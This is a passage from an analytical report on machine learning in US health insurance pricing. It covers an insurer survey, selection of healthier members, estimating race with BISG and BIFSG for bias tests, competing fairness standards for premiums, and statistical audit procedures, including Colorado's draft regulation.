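| Claims history | 11 | 11 | 13 | 7 |
| Morbidity | 9 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| Projected enrolment | 7 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Value of benefits and cost-sharing | 5 | 4* | 4 | 1 |
| Geography | 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Social factors | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Age | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Tobacco | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
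| Drug rebates | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Network of doctors and hospitals | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| State-subsidized programmes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other, such as biometrics | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

*The full NAIC report gives 4; Humphreys' summary gives 3.

Humphreys reports that no company had put AI into production to calculate any of these factors, so plan design would have to account for all 22 companies behind the published 37%. Eight companies had working plan-design systems in the individual market, seven in the small-group market and seven in the large-group market. These are 22 different companies only if none is counted twice, but at least 50 of the 93 companies sell both individual and small-group plans, so plan design probably does not account for all 22.

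The statement that no rating model was in production also rests on incomplete answers. The full NAIC report gives a stage of development for only 33 of the 77 "yes" answers in the individual market, 33 of 75 in the small-group market and 35 of 85 in the large-group market. It records a stage for only three of the 17 individual-market insurers interested in trend models. The stage figures for the individual and small-group markets are identical in every row, which may be because the same companies answered both questions or because someone copied the wrong table.

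When the survey asked insurers to name the models they used for pricing and plan design, three individual-market insurers listed a morbidity model and a trend model. Five small-group insurers listed models for new business and renewals, a risk score, and a model of high-cost claimants. Some of these may only inform an underwriter's judgement, and other models on the same lists were for Medicare Advantage, which the survey did not cover. The safest reading is that, among the answers that gave a stage, no insurer reported a rating factor in production. The survey does not establish that machine learning had no influence on premiums.

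### Attracting healthier members when the price is fixed

An insurer that cannot charge sick people more can still try to enrol fewer of them. It can offer a low premium with a high deductible, leave a leading cancer hospital out of its network, or require large co-payments for HIV drugs. Healthy buyers hardly notice these choices, while people who need the care look elsewhere. A model trained on claims can help an insurer see which benefits attract which members.

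In *Machine learning in health financing*, Mathauer and Oranje (2023) warn that insurers could use claims analysis and more precise risk scores in this way, though the same tools could improve benefits or direct more money to people with greater needs. They cite a South African insurer that analysed members' supermarket purchases, gym visits and use of care, and gave selected customers lower premiums for healthy behaviour. People who cannot exercise or afford the recommended food have less to gain from joining such a scheme. Mathauer and Oranje had little evidence, however, on how often such harms occur.

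Insurers can use marketing to select members before people compare plans. In the NAIC survey, 31 of the 76 individual-market insurers were using, planning or exploring AI to identify potential customer groups, and 24 of those had it in production. Some used "likely-to-buy" models to predict who would buy a policy. Such a model can favour healthy people even without health data. If past buyers of a high-deductible plan were mostly young and healthy, an insurer using the model will send its next advertisements to similar people.

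In the small-group market, the insurer can also choose which kind of plan to recommend. One company told the NAIC that it used AI to predict a group's cost, disease prevalence and overall risk, and could use the results to recommend products. Of the 18 insurers interested in using AI to find candidates for self-funding or stop-loss cover, nine already had it in production.

When healthy firms leave the community-rated pool, costs can rise substantially for the firms that stay. Suppose a pool contains 80 people who each cost $300 a month and 20 who each cost $1,400, for an average of $520. If 40 of the healthier people move to level-funded plans, the average expected cost behind the premium for the remaining 60 rises by 28%, to about $667, although nobody has become sicker. Risk adjustment can compensate insurers for differences within the community-rated market, but self-funded plans do not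 pay into it.

Milliman's *Simulating the impact of shifts to level-funded plans* (2025), which Blue Cross Blue Shield of Louisiana funded, models a rational employer choosing between a community-rated plan and a level-funded one. An employer with healthy workers gains from the level-funded plan because the price is based on its own risk. If its workers later fall ill, the employer can return to the community-rated market, where insurers must accept it and may not charge it more because of its workers' health.

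Enrolment and prices have moved in line with this reasoning. Rosanes's *Half the small-group market has left ACA plans* summarizes figures from CBO's *Health Insurance Options for Small Businesses* (2026). The share of small-group enrolment in self-insured and other plans without community rating rose from 18% in 2014 to 46% in 2024. Over the same decade, average premiums rose by 46% in community-rated plans and 35% in experience-rated ones. In Ohio, Kentucky and Georgia, community-rated plans had 10% or less of the market by 2024. Michigan, where they had 83%, was among the states with the slowest premium growth.

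Insurers' proposed premiums for 2027 also suggest that the pool is becoming sicker. KFF's *How Much and Why Premiums Are Going Up for Small Businesses* (2026) found a median proposed increase of 14% among nearly 300 small-group insurers. According to Becker's *Insurers propose 14% small group premium bump for 2027*, the median insurer expected medical costs to grow by 10.8%, and insurers attributed much of the market's decline to healthier groups moving to level-funded plans. About three percentage points of the increase seem to come from something other than medical costs, though subtracting one median from the other gives only a rough figure.

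These figures do not show how much of the movement AI caused. Level-funded plans can attract firms with healthy workers by using an ordinary questionnaire, and Rosanes points out that concentration among hospitals and insurers also affects premiums. To measure a model's contribution, an auditor would need a record of every firm the insurer scored and the plan it recommended to each. The auditor could then check whether firms with low risk scores received more level-funded offers than higher-scoring firms of similar size and industry, and compare the result with a period before the insurer used the model.

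## Obtaining or estimating race and ethnicity for a bias test

To test whether an insurer's premiums or plan offers differ by race, an auditor needs to know the race of the people who received them. Commercial insurers often don't have this information. They can ask their members, look in clinic or government records, or estimate race from names and addresses. All of these methods produce errors, which can make a gap between groups look smaller or larger than it is.

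### How much insurers know

The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a nonprofit that accredits health plans, tracks how complete the plans' race and ethnicity records are. Harrington (2024), in *Building a Foundation of Equity Data for Action*, showed insurance regulators that commercial plans had a race on file for 57% of members in 2023, but only 32% of members had reported it themselves. For ethnicity (whether a person is Hispanic), the figures were 56% and 23%. Since 2020, the share of members with a race on file had risen by 13 percentage points and the self-reported share by three, so most of the growth probably came from estimates.

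Gaps like these can make a test impossible for small groups. NCQA (2024) looked at 400 commercial plans that reported how many children had check-ups. About 72% had enough children to give separate rates for at least two racial groups, but only 10% could do so for every group.

NCQA's *Race and Ethnicity Stratification Resource Guide* (2026) attributes the shortage of self-reported data to members' mistrust, staff who are uncomfortable asking, and limited computer systems. Uncertainty about the law adds to the shortage. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, wrote that health plans could ask new members about their race but could not obtain this information for existing members. Harrington, citing a 2022 review led by the Urban Institute, described the legal position as received wisdom that should be challenged and wanted states to clarify what is legal.

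### Asking members or using existing records

NCQA calls self-identification the gold standard, because race in these tests means the group a person identifies with. But many people don't answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. If the members who don't answer because they distrust the insurer are also the ones it treats worst, a test that covers only those who answered will miss some of the bias.

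NCQA calls self-reported data "direct", but the category includes Medicare's enrolment records, and Medicare fills some gaps in those with estimates. The category also includes members who declined to answer, so an auditor should check whether a plan has counted those members' race and ethnicity as known.

Clinics, vaccine registries and food assistance programmes may already have members' race and ethnicity on record, so the insurer need not ask. But the person who filled in the form may have guessed. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*, an older study of the Department of Veterans Affairs, compared the race recorded from staff observation with patients' own reports. Staff had correctly identified 97.6% of White and 94.0% of Black patients, but between 26.6% and 83.0% of patients in other minority groups. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender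 identity and REaL data* found that the race in the health record differed from the patient's own answer for 13% of patients at one academic medical centre, though only 117 people completed that survey.

Insurers' own files have had larger errors. *Health plan administrative records versus birth certificate records* (Smith, Iyer and colleagues, 2010) checked one health plan's records for 325,810 children and found race wrong or missing for 33.6% and ethnicity for 23.1%. The errors were most common among minority children. The figures are old, and missing entries account for a large part of them.

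Patients' race may also be recorded too late for a bias test. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, studied the records of more than five million primary care patients, which show when each entry was added. Clinics recorded many patients' race only after repeated contact, and the delays differed between racial groups. When the researchers recalculated health outcomes using only the entries available at the time, errors of ten percentage points or more were not uncommon for individual practices. Estimating the missing entries from names and addresses did not reliably correct these errors. An insurer testing a new model on recent members could have the same problem.

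### The order in which insurers use these sources

In the NAIC survey, 32 companies said they apply statistical methods to infer protected attributes and 52 said they do not. Since 63 of these companies said they test their models' outcomes for bias, at least 31 test without inferring these attributes. Those companies may rely on recorded race, or test only for attributes they already know, such as age and sex. The count of 32 is uncertain, because elsewhere in the survey only 11 companies in the individual market reported imputing race or other values.

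Humphreys describes a three-stage order for finding each member's race:

1. Look for it in administrative and clinical records.
2. If it is missing or the records conflict, derive it from other information about the person or the family.
3. If that fails, estimate it with BIFSG, which uses first name, surname and address.

Humphreys thinks this may be more accurate than using BIFSG for everyone, but BIFSG does not always return a result, so some members are still not assigned a race. The middle stage can also assign the wrong race when members of a family identify differently.

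When two records conflict, NCQA advises plans to prefer the more specific value and the one with the clearer origin. For example, if enrolment data list a member as African American and a clinic of unknown reliability lists her as White, the plan should use the enrolment data. An auditor should record the source of every value, because a test that pools values from all three stages mixes members whose race is nearly certain with members whose race is guessed.

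### How BISG and BIFSG work

Insurers in the survey named BIFSG most often, followed by BISG, which leaves out the first name, and a neighbourhood deprivation index, a much cruder guide to race. BISG starts with the racial make-up of everyone in the census with a given surname, then adjusts it for where the person lives. For race r, surname s and area g, the formula is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

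where P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to race r, and P(g | r) is the share of all people of race r who live in that area. The sum runs over every racial group r′, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose there are only two groups, and 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are White. A member with that surname lives in an area that is home to 0.2% of all Black people and 0.05% of all White people. Multiplying the surname share by the area share gives 0.60 × 0.002 = 0.0012 for Black and 0.40 × 0.0005 = 0.0002 for White. The probability that she is Black is therefore 0.0012 / (0.0012 + 0.0002), or about 86%.

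BIFSG also multiplies each product by the share of people of that race who have the member's first name. If 0.1% of Black people and 0.3% of White people have her first name, the probability that she is Black falls from 86% to 67%.

The BISG formula is correct only if, among people of the same race, knowing someone's surname does not help predict their address. BIFSG requires the same of first names. This assumption fails when relatives with the same surname live near one another, and when racial categories are broad. For example, *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) notes that Asian Americans named Gupta are more likely than other Asian Americans to have a higher income and to live in the eastern United States.

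The census figures used in the formula also have faults. In *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues point out that the census undercounts minority groups and that its surname list omits names with fewer than 100 bearers, which removes many minority surnames. *ℓBISG* (2026) presents a variant of BISG that needs only lists of names typical of each group. The variant performed as well as standard BISG on voter records from Florida and North Carolina. An insurer's members may also differ from the national population. In that case, McCartan and colleagues recommend replacing the national racial shares with those of the insurer's members, if the insurer knows them.

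The usual BISG categories leave out some groups, such as Middle Eastern or North African people. NCQA has required plans to report a category for this group since measurement year 2026, according to its *Data, Measurement and Equity*.

Gourevitch, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care*, used self-reported race for 19% of the Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts members they studied and estimated race for the other 81%. The estimates came from the insurer's version of BIFSG, which also used vaccine registry data. The insurer trained it on some of the members who had reported their race and tested it on the rest of that group. It correctly identified 99.1% of White members but only 74.8% of Hispanic members, and it classified about 18% of members who were not White as White. These figures describe members who volunteered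 their race, and the method may be less accurate for those who did not.

### Why a measured gap can shrink or grow

The simplest way to use BIFSG is to label each person with their most likely group, then compare average premiums by label. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that two mechanisms distort this comparison, and that they can do so in opposite directions.

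One problem is that some people labelled Black are White and some labelled White are Black, so each label's average premium includes people from the other group. Suppose the true average premiums are $600 for Black members and $500 for White members, and labelling errors are unrelated to price. If 70% of those labelled Black are Black, their average is 0.70 × $600 + 0.30 × $500 = $570. If 5% of those labelled White are Black, their average is 0.05 × $600 + 0.95 × $500 = $505. The measured gap is then $65 instead of $100.

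The other mechanism operates when labelling errors are related to price. BIFSG uses addresses, and many premiums also depend on them. A White person in a mostly Black area is more likely to be labelled Black. If premiums are higher there, she pays more and raises the average for people labelled Black. The table shows the same example with and without this link between errors and price. In both versions, the 900 Black members pay an average of $600 and the 4,100 White members pay an average of $500.

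| Members | Number | Average premium, errors unrelated to price | Average premium, errors related to price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, labelled Black | 700 | $600 | $620 |
| White, labelled Black | 300 | $500 | $600 |
| Black, labelled White | 200 | $600 | $530 |
| White, labelled White | 3,800 | $500 | $492 |
| Measured gap | | $65 | $120 |

The labels are equally accurate in both versions, so an auditor cannot tell from their accuracy whether the measured gap is too small or too large.

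Xin and colleagues tested this on 1.85 million registered voters in North Carolina, whose records include self-reported race. Because no public file contains these voters' real premiums, the researchers assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their age group, sex and ZIP code, taken from a website that quotes prices for a standard driver with a clean record. The data covered 100 ZIP codes.

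Of the voters whom BIFSG labelled Black, 74% had described themselves as Black. But according to the paper's counts, BIFSG labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black and labelled 32% as White. The researchers then measured how much more each group paid per month than White voters.

| Group | Gap by reported race | Gap from mixing alone | Gap by BIFSG label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
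| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |

The middle column replaces each voter's premium with the average for the voter's reported race, which removes any link between labelling errors and price within a group. Every gap then shrank because the labelling errors mixed the groups. With the actual premiums, the gap for Black voters was 29% too large, while those for Asian and Hispanic voters were still too small. After adjustment for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was still too large, at $2.27 by label compared with $1.74 by reported race.

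BIFSG's errors were larger in ZIP codes whose racial make-up differed most from the state's. After the researchers adjusted for this difference and for local economic conditions, the remaining errors were still correlated with premiums.

The study does not establish how large these distortions would be in health insurance. Its premiums varied only by ZIP code, age and sex, so location mattered more than it would in most real quotes. Health insurers often set prices for areas much larger than a ZIP code, which should weaken the link between labelling errors and price.

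### Using probabilities instead of labels

An auditor can avoid labels by letting each person count partly in each group. The member with an 86% probability of being Black adds 0.86 of a person to the Black average and 0.14 to the White average. If pᵢ is person i's probability of being Black and yᵢ is her premium, the estimated Black average is

Σ pᵢyᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Chen and colleagues give an example in which weighting by probability gives the true gap in approval rates. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The advantaged group makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, so the true gap is 40 percentage points. Weighting by probability also gives 40 points, whereas labelling everyone as a member of their neighbourhood's majority group gives 100.

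Weights fail when race makes a difference among people with the same name and address. Suppose everyone in an area has a 50% probability of being Black, Black residents pay $600 and White residents pay $500. Both weighted averages are $550, and the gap disappears. In a large sample, the error in the estimated Black average is

−E[Cov(y, B | Z)] / P(B)

where B is 1 for a Black person and 0 for anyone else, and Z is the information behind the probability, such as surname and area. If Black members pay more than White members with the same name and area, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low.

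The error can be large even when the probabilities are accurate. McCartan and colleagues tested the method on party registration in North Carolina, where Black and White voters' rates of Democratic registration differed by 54.6 percentage points. The standard BISG estimate of that difference was 24.1 points.

Gourevitch and colleagues weighted their averages by each patient's race probabilities. For their regressions, they assigned each patient a race at random according to those probabilities, repeated this ten times and combined the results. Black patients paid an average of $2,398 out of pocket for maternity care, compared with $2,036 for White patients. Random assignment allows for uncertainty about each person's race, but it can have the same bias as weighting if the probabilities are estimated without using what the patient paid, so the true gap could be larger.

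### Corrected estimates and bounds

McCartan and colleagues' own method, BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), starts from the same BISG probabilities but compares surnames within an area. Suppose an area has equal numbers of people with two surnames. People with one surname have a 20% probability of being Black and pay $520 on average, while people with the other have an 80% probability and pay $580. The average price therefore rises by $60 as the Black share rises by 60 percentage points. If the surname itself has no effect on price, the estimated gap between Black people and everyone else is $100. Weighting each person's price by the BISG probabilities would give an estimate of only $36.

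The full method fits a statistical model to many surnames and areas at once. It estimated the party registration gap at 48.5 points, removing 80% of the error in the standard estimate, but it may not be as accurate for insurance premiums. The method also assumes that surnames have no effect of their own on the outcome once race, area and other recorded characteristics are known. This assumption fails if a broker gives worse offers to people with certain names. It can also fail within broad categories such as Asian, where surname indicates national origin and often income.

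For prices that depend on location, *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) discusses estimating race from surname alone. The estimates approach the right answer as the sample grows, but they are less precise.

Bounds require fewer assumptions. Xin and colleagues describe work by Kallus, Mao and Zhou showing that probabilities alone usually can't identify a single gap, only a range of gaps that fit the data. If half the people in an area are Black, and half of all residents pay $600 while the rest pay $500, Black residents could be paying anywhere from $100 less to $100 more than White residents. The range is much narrower in a highly segregated area. If the range includes zero, an auditor can't tell which group pays more. Reporting that range may frustrate a regulator, but it is more honest than reporting a precise figure that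 rests on an unlikely assumption.

Self-reported race helps with all of these methods, even if fewer than half of members provide it. The insurer can measure the gap among those members by reported race, then by estimated race, to see how far off the estimated gap is. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use such data to improve the race probabilities, by basing them on the outcome under study as well as name and address. In their tests on home loans and voter records, this made the estimated gaps more accurate. An insurer would still need to check that members who report their race resemble those who don't.

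### Consent, misuse and the case against inferring race

When a member declines to state her race, estimating it overrides her choice. Under the three-stage order, an insurer with no race on file may still estimate it from the name and address she supplied for other reasons. One company in the NAIC survey mentioned inferring race from speech, which a member who phones the insurer could hardly avoid. Even where the law permits such estimates, members may object to a company assigning them a race without asking, and discovering it could make them less willing to answer in future.

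An insurer that estimates race to test its marketing for bias could also end up using the estimates in a model that chooses whom to advertise to. NCQA says plans may use estimated race to measure gaps across a population, but not to assume an individual's characteristics or guide that person's care. However, its auditors do not have to check whether plans follow this guidance or whether the estimates are accurate.

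Opponents can also argue that the results are too unreliable to test for bias. Chen and colleagues report that US regulators used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car lender, and that later studies found the method tended to overstate gaps. An insurer could likewise be accused on the basis of an overstated gap. Estimates that mix people from different groups can also shrink the measured gap, and an insurer could then cite the smaller gap as proof that its prices are fair.

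The argument for inferring race is that a model can still treat groups differently when an insurer refuses to estimate it. With self-reported race for only about a third of commercial members, many insurers could not detect a gap among the rest without estimates. An insurer that finds a gap can act on it. Harrington describes a plan that found lower COVID-19 vaccination rates among its Black members and worked with community organizations. The rate rose from 48.7% to 54.8%, though some of the increase might have happened anyway.

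On balance, estimating race for a test seems defensible when the insurer cannot get enough answers from members and uses the estimates only for group averages. The insurer does not need to record a race in anyone's file. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes LinkedIn's system, which measures fairness using BISG probabilities instead of labels. Xin and colleagues also point to a British government proposal for trusted third parties, which could hold people's demographic data and run the test without showing anyone's race to the company.

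Leaving out members who decline to give their race or ethnicity respects their choice, but it could hide a gap if the insurer treats them differently from everyone else. The auditor could at least compare their average premiums and plan offers with those of other members, which doesn't require estimating their race.

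## Testing premiums for unfair discrimination

If an auditor finds that a health insurer charges Black members an average of $18 a month more than white members, she needs a standard to decide whether the difference is unfair. In insurance law, unfair discrimination is a difference in treatment that the law forbids or that risk does not justify, though definitions vary by state. Researchers have turned this idea into several numerical tests, but a premium that passes one often fails another.

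### Four standards for a fair premium

In the formulas below, P is the premium, Y is the cost of a person's claims, E means the average, and A and B are two protected groups.

Actuarial fairness is the principle that a premium should match expected cost. For every person i,

Pᵢ = E[Yᵢ]

Defenders of risk-based pricing argue that people should pay for the risk they bring to the pool, and that people with equal risks should pay equal premiums. It also helps keep low-risk customers in the pool, because they have no reason to leave for a cheaper insurer.

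The difficulty is that nobody can observe one person's expected cost. The 52-year-old woman with diabetes is a woman of 52, a person with diabetes and a resident of her ZIP code, and each of these classes has a different average cost. Her "fair" price therefore depends on which columns the insurer has. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, includes a paper with Michele Loi that proposes a check on groups instead. Among people who pay the same premium, average claims should be the same in each group:

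E[Y | P, A] = E[Y | P, B]

This is the calibration test that Obermeyer and colleagues applied to risk scores, with the premium in place of the score.

Another standard is to leave the protected attribute out of the model. The premium is then

P = E[Y | X]

where X is everything else the insurer knows. This rule is easy to check, the insurer does not need to hold anyone's race, and two people with the same recorded details pay the same price. Europe took this approach to sex, which insurers have not been allowed to use in pricing since a court ruling took effect in 2012. Baumann cites a finding that premiums then rose for everyone.

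Demographic parity requires equal average premiums:

E[P | A] = E[P | B]

The best argument for demographic parity, which requires that premiums not differ between groups, is that one group's higher costs may come from poverty, pollution or poor medical care, and a higher premium adds to that disadvantage. The test also prevents insurers from justifying a gap by citing "legitimate" factors.

However, an insurer can achieve equal averages by treating individuals badly. Suppose low-risk people pay $300 and high-risk people $600. Group A has two low-risk members and one high-risk member, so it pays $400 on average, while group B has one low-risk member and two high-risk members and pays $500. If group A also has a fourth, exceptionally healthy member, the insurer can equalize the averages at $500 by charging that person $800.

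Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, raise a different objection to strict demographic parity, which requires the whole distribution of premiums to be the same for each group. They imagine a factor that determines expected claims, so that also knowing a person's protected group does not improve the prediction. The factor correlates with group membership at one insurer but not at another. Strict demographic parity would stop only the first insurer from using it.

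Conditional demographic parity allows for accepted risk factors, F. It requires equal average premiums across groups once those factors are held constant:

E[P | F, A] = E[P | F, B]

If a regulator accepts age as a factor, for example, a group may pay more because its members are older, but not more than other people of the same age. This is a reasonable compromise between charging for risk and protecting groups. It also shifts the debate to which factors should be accepted, and the public can see that list. However, adjusting for enough factors can make almost any gap between groups disappear.

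### Why leaving out the protected attribute is not enough

Suppose group A costs $400 a month per person and group B $600, and the two groups are equal in number. In one area 80% of residents belong to group B, and in the other 20% do. Where people live has no effect of its own on their costs. The insurer deletes the group column and trains a model on area alone, which gives these premiums:

0.8 × $600 + 0.2 × $400 = $560

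0.2 × $600 + 0.8 × $400 = $440

Lindholm and colleagues give the general formula. For groups g, with Pr for probability,

E[Y | X] = Σ E[Y | X, g] × Pr(g | X)

The last term is the probability that a person belongs to each group, given everything else the insurer knows. Fitting costs to area has the same result as using this probability, even though the model never calculates it explicitly. This is proxy discrimination, in which a variable affects a price partly because it carries information about a protected attribute.

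Group B members pay $536 on average and group A members $464, a gap of $72. A group A member in the mostly-B area pays $160 more than her expected cost because of who her neighbours are.

More data can make this worse. If the insurer bought consumer data that sorted people into their groups with 95% accuracy, the model would predict costs better, still without a group column. The two premiums would be $590 and $410, and the gap between the groups' average premiums would grow to $162.

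### Why the standards conflict

The table compares three ways of charging the people in this example. Each one raises $500 per person on average.

| Pricing rule | Average for A | Average for B | Leaves out the group | Actuarially fair | Equal averages | Conditional parity, if area is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group pays its own cost | $400 | $600 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Price by area | $464 | $536 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
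| One price for everyone | $500 | $500 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If the groups' average costs differ, premiums that match costs must also differ on average, so no set of premiums can satisfy both actuarial fairness and equal averages. Better data or a better model will not remove this conflict. The last column also depends on whether the regulator accepts area as a risk factor. If it does not, pricing by area fails conditional parity by $72.

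Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, treat a tariff as a set of price classes, measure how much the mix of protected groups differs between them, and calculate how far premiums must depart from costs to reduce that difference. When there are finitely many levels of risk, some difference may be unavoidable if everyone pays exactly the price of their own risk. Reducing the difference below that level forces premiums away from costs. In the example, the only tariff that matches costs puts all of group A in one class and all of group B in the other, and merging the classes moves every premium $100 away from cost.

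Hansen and colleagues also prove that two tariffs with equally large differences in group mix can have to depart from cost by very different amounts to reach the same result for the groups. A regulator therefore cannot tell from the mix alone how far a fairness rule will move premiums away from cost.

*α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) treats fairness as a continuum between actuarial pricing and solidarity. It limits how much premiums can vary within a risk class instead of comparing demographic groups.

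### The case for pooling health costs regardless of risk

The argument for charging by risk is weaker for health insurance than for car insurance. A driver can lower her risk by slowing down, but a person born with a heart defect did not cause her high costs and can do little to lower them. Charging by risk makes insurance most expensive for the people who most need care. Pooling risk also protects people who are healthy now, since a 30-year-old who pays more than her expected cost today may have diabetes at 52. Baumann also cites the argument that society has a duty of justice to meet people's health needs, which can justify making low-risk people contribute more than they expect to claim.

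There are serious objections to pooling costs this way. A young worker on a low wage may subsidize a wealthy older neighbour. An insurer in a competitive market also can't pool costs like this alone, because its healthy customers will leave, so the state has to make healthy people join, subsidize them or impose the same rule on every insurer.

*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) reports that Ireland's private health insurers charge uniform premiums within each plan, and treats this as strict demographic parity. According to the paper, market-wide fairness can still suffer if the scheme for sharing risk between insurers is weak. Average premiums could also differ between groups that choose different plans.

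Baumann and Loi reject equal averages as a standard, but they assume a private market in which members share only the cost of bad luck and healthy people don't subsidize sick ones. Their argument therefore suits medically underwritten products better than ACA plans, where Congress has required that subsidy.

### Huang and Hooker's audit

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, turn two of these ideas, conditional demographic parity and proxy discrimination, into an audit procedure. The auditor makes every choice before looking at the data:

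1. Choose the criterion. Conditional parity suits a question about the overall price gap, and the proxy test suits a suspicion about a particular variable.
2. Name the protected attribute and, if it has to be estimated, the method and its expected accuracy.
3. List the accepted risk factors, following the regulator's guidance where there is any.
4. Define the outcome, such as the quoted premium, expected claims or the decision to approve an application.
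5. Set the tolerance, meaning the largest gap that still counts as acceptable.
6. Choose the formula for the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between samples.
7. Define the scope. Each company gets its own audit, with a correction if the auditor tests several variables.
8. Design a representative sample of customer profiles, large enough to reach a verdict.

Fixing the list of factors in advance matters most. In the two-area example, an auditor who added area after seeing the results could reduce the gap from $72 to zero.

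The auditor then collects all the quotes within a short period, so that the insurer does not update its model partway through, and records the time and model version for each. Huang and Hooker draw the profiles from the people the company insures. Hansen and colleagues point out that a regulator may care about prospective customers instead, who can differ from current members. If high quotes have driven a group away, a sample of current members will contain few of the people those quotes harmed.

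To measure the gap, the auditor fits a regression:

P = μ + βG + γF + r

G is 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for others, F stands for the accepted factors, and r is what the regression leaves unexplained. The estimate of β is the price gap between the two groups after allowing for F.

Standard regression software usually gets the uncertainty in β wrong here. It treats r as random noise of constant size, but a pricing algorithm returns the same quote every time for the same profile. What is left over is the part of the pricing formula that a simple regression cannot reproduce, and it may be larger for some groups than for others. Huang and Hooker use an existing correction known as HC3, which estimates the variance of the coefficients as

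(XᵀX)⁻¹ [Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ rᵢ² / (1 − hᵢ)²] (XᵀX)⁻¹

Here X is the table of audit data, xᵢ is the row for profile i, rᵢ is the unexplained part of its price, and hᵢ measures how unusual the profile is. On real quotes, the corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary ones, so an auditor can't fix the problem by widening every interval a little.

### Reaching a verdict

Huang and Hooker set the tolerance at 5% of the mean premium, a figure they take from a draft Colorado regulation. On a mean premium of $500 a month, that is $25 in either direction. The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval, which is the estimated gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, and compares it with the tolerance.

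| Estimated gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | $6 | $8 to $28 | Insufficient information |
| $18 | $3 | $13 to $23 | Pass |
| $40 | $6 | $30 to $50 | Fail |

In the top row, the true gap could plausibly be above or below the $25 tolerance, so the auditor can neither pass nor fail the model. With a standard error of $3, the whole interval is within the tolerance and the model passes.

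An ordinary significance test checks whether the gap could be zero. The gap would be significant in all three rows, and in a small sample the test could miss a large gap. Under Huang and Hooker's rule, an insurer passes only if the data show that the gap is small, so having too little data does not help it pass.

The auditor can use a pilot to estimate the sample size she needs. If 2,000 profiles gave the standard error of $6 and the true gap is $18, she would need about 9,100 profiles for an 80% chance of a pass. She would need so many because $18 is close to the limit.

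A gap can pass the test and still be harmful. A gap of $18 a month costs each member of the group $216 a year. Huang and Hooker acknowledge that their tolerances come from regulatory proposals, not from an analysis of how much harm people suffer. They also require the ratio between the groups' premiums to stay between 0.80 and 1.25, but any gap within 5% automatically meets that requirement.

### Looking for the variable responsible

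When a model fails, the auditor can look for variables that act as proxies. She fits two regressions, which differ only in whether they include the protected group. W is the suspected variable:

P = μ + φW + γF + r

P = μ′ + φ′W + κG + γ′F + r′

If adding the group variable G to the model changes the coefficient on W from φ to φ′, the original coefficient reflected some of the group's influence. Huang and Hooker flag a variable if the difference φ − φ′ is statistically significant and larger than 10% of φ, a threshold they chose themselves.

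Both coefficients come from the same quotes, so they tend to move together. The variance of the shift is

Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2Cov(φ, φ′)

Huang and Hooker write that standard practice omits the covariance term, making the shift look much less certain than it is. For one insurer, the test statistic for a 12.5% shift was 1.34 without the term, below the 1.645 needed for significance, and 15.73 with it.

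Even with the right formula, the test can miss proxy discrimination if the auditor runs it only on premiums. In the two-area example, area alone determines the price, so its coefficient is $120 in both regressions and the shift is zero. If the auditor uses claims costs as the outcome, the coefficient on area falls from $120 to zero when she adds the group, which reveals the proxy. Huang and Hooker allow expected claims as an outcome and note that the FTC applied the same logic to claims costs in its 2007 study of credit scores in car insurance. An auditor of a health insurer should run the test on claims as well as premiums.

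### Colorado's draft test

Colorado came close to requiring such tests. In September 2023 its insurance regulator released a draft regulation for life insurers that use external consumer data, according to the law firm Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would have required insurers to estimate each customer's race or ethnicity with BIFSG, then compare the premium per $1,000 of cover for Hispanic, Black and Asian Pacific Islander customers with that for white customers. Insurers could control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.

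The test would end if the difference was not statistically significant (a p-value of 0.05 or more) or was under 5% of the average premium rate. If the difference was significant and at least 5%, the insurer would have to compare coefficients with and without race, as in the proxy test. Insurers would test approvals in the same way, with a threshold of five percentage points.

Testing for statistical significance first favours insurers with little data. Suppose the mean premium is $500 and the estimated gap is $60, with a standard error of $40. The gap is 12% of the mean premium but not statistically significant, so Colorado's draft would require nothing more of the insurer. Huang and Hooker's interval would run from about −$6 to $126, and their test would give a verdict of "insufficient information".

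The last step of the draft, by contrast, is too strict. It would treat an external variable as unfairly discriminatory if the variable's coefficient changed at all. Adding a column to a regression nearly always changes the other coefficients slightly, so almost any external variable could fail this step.

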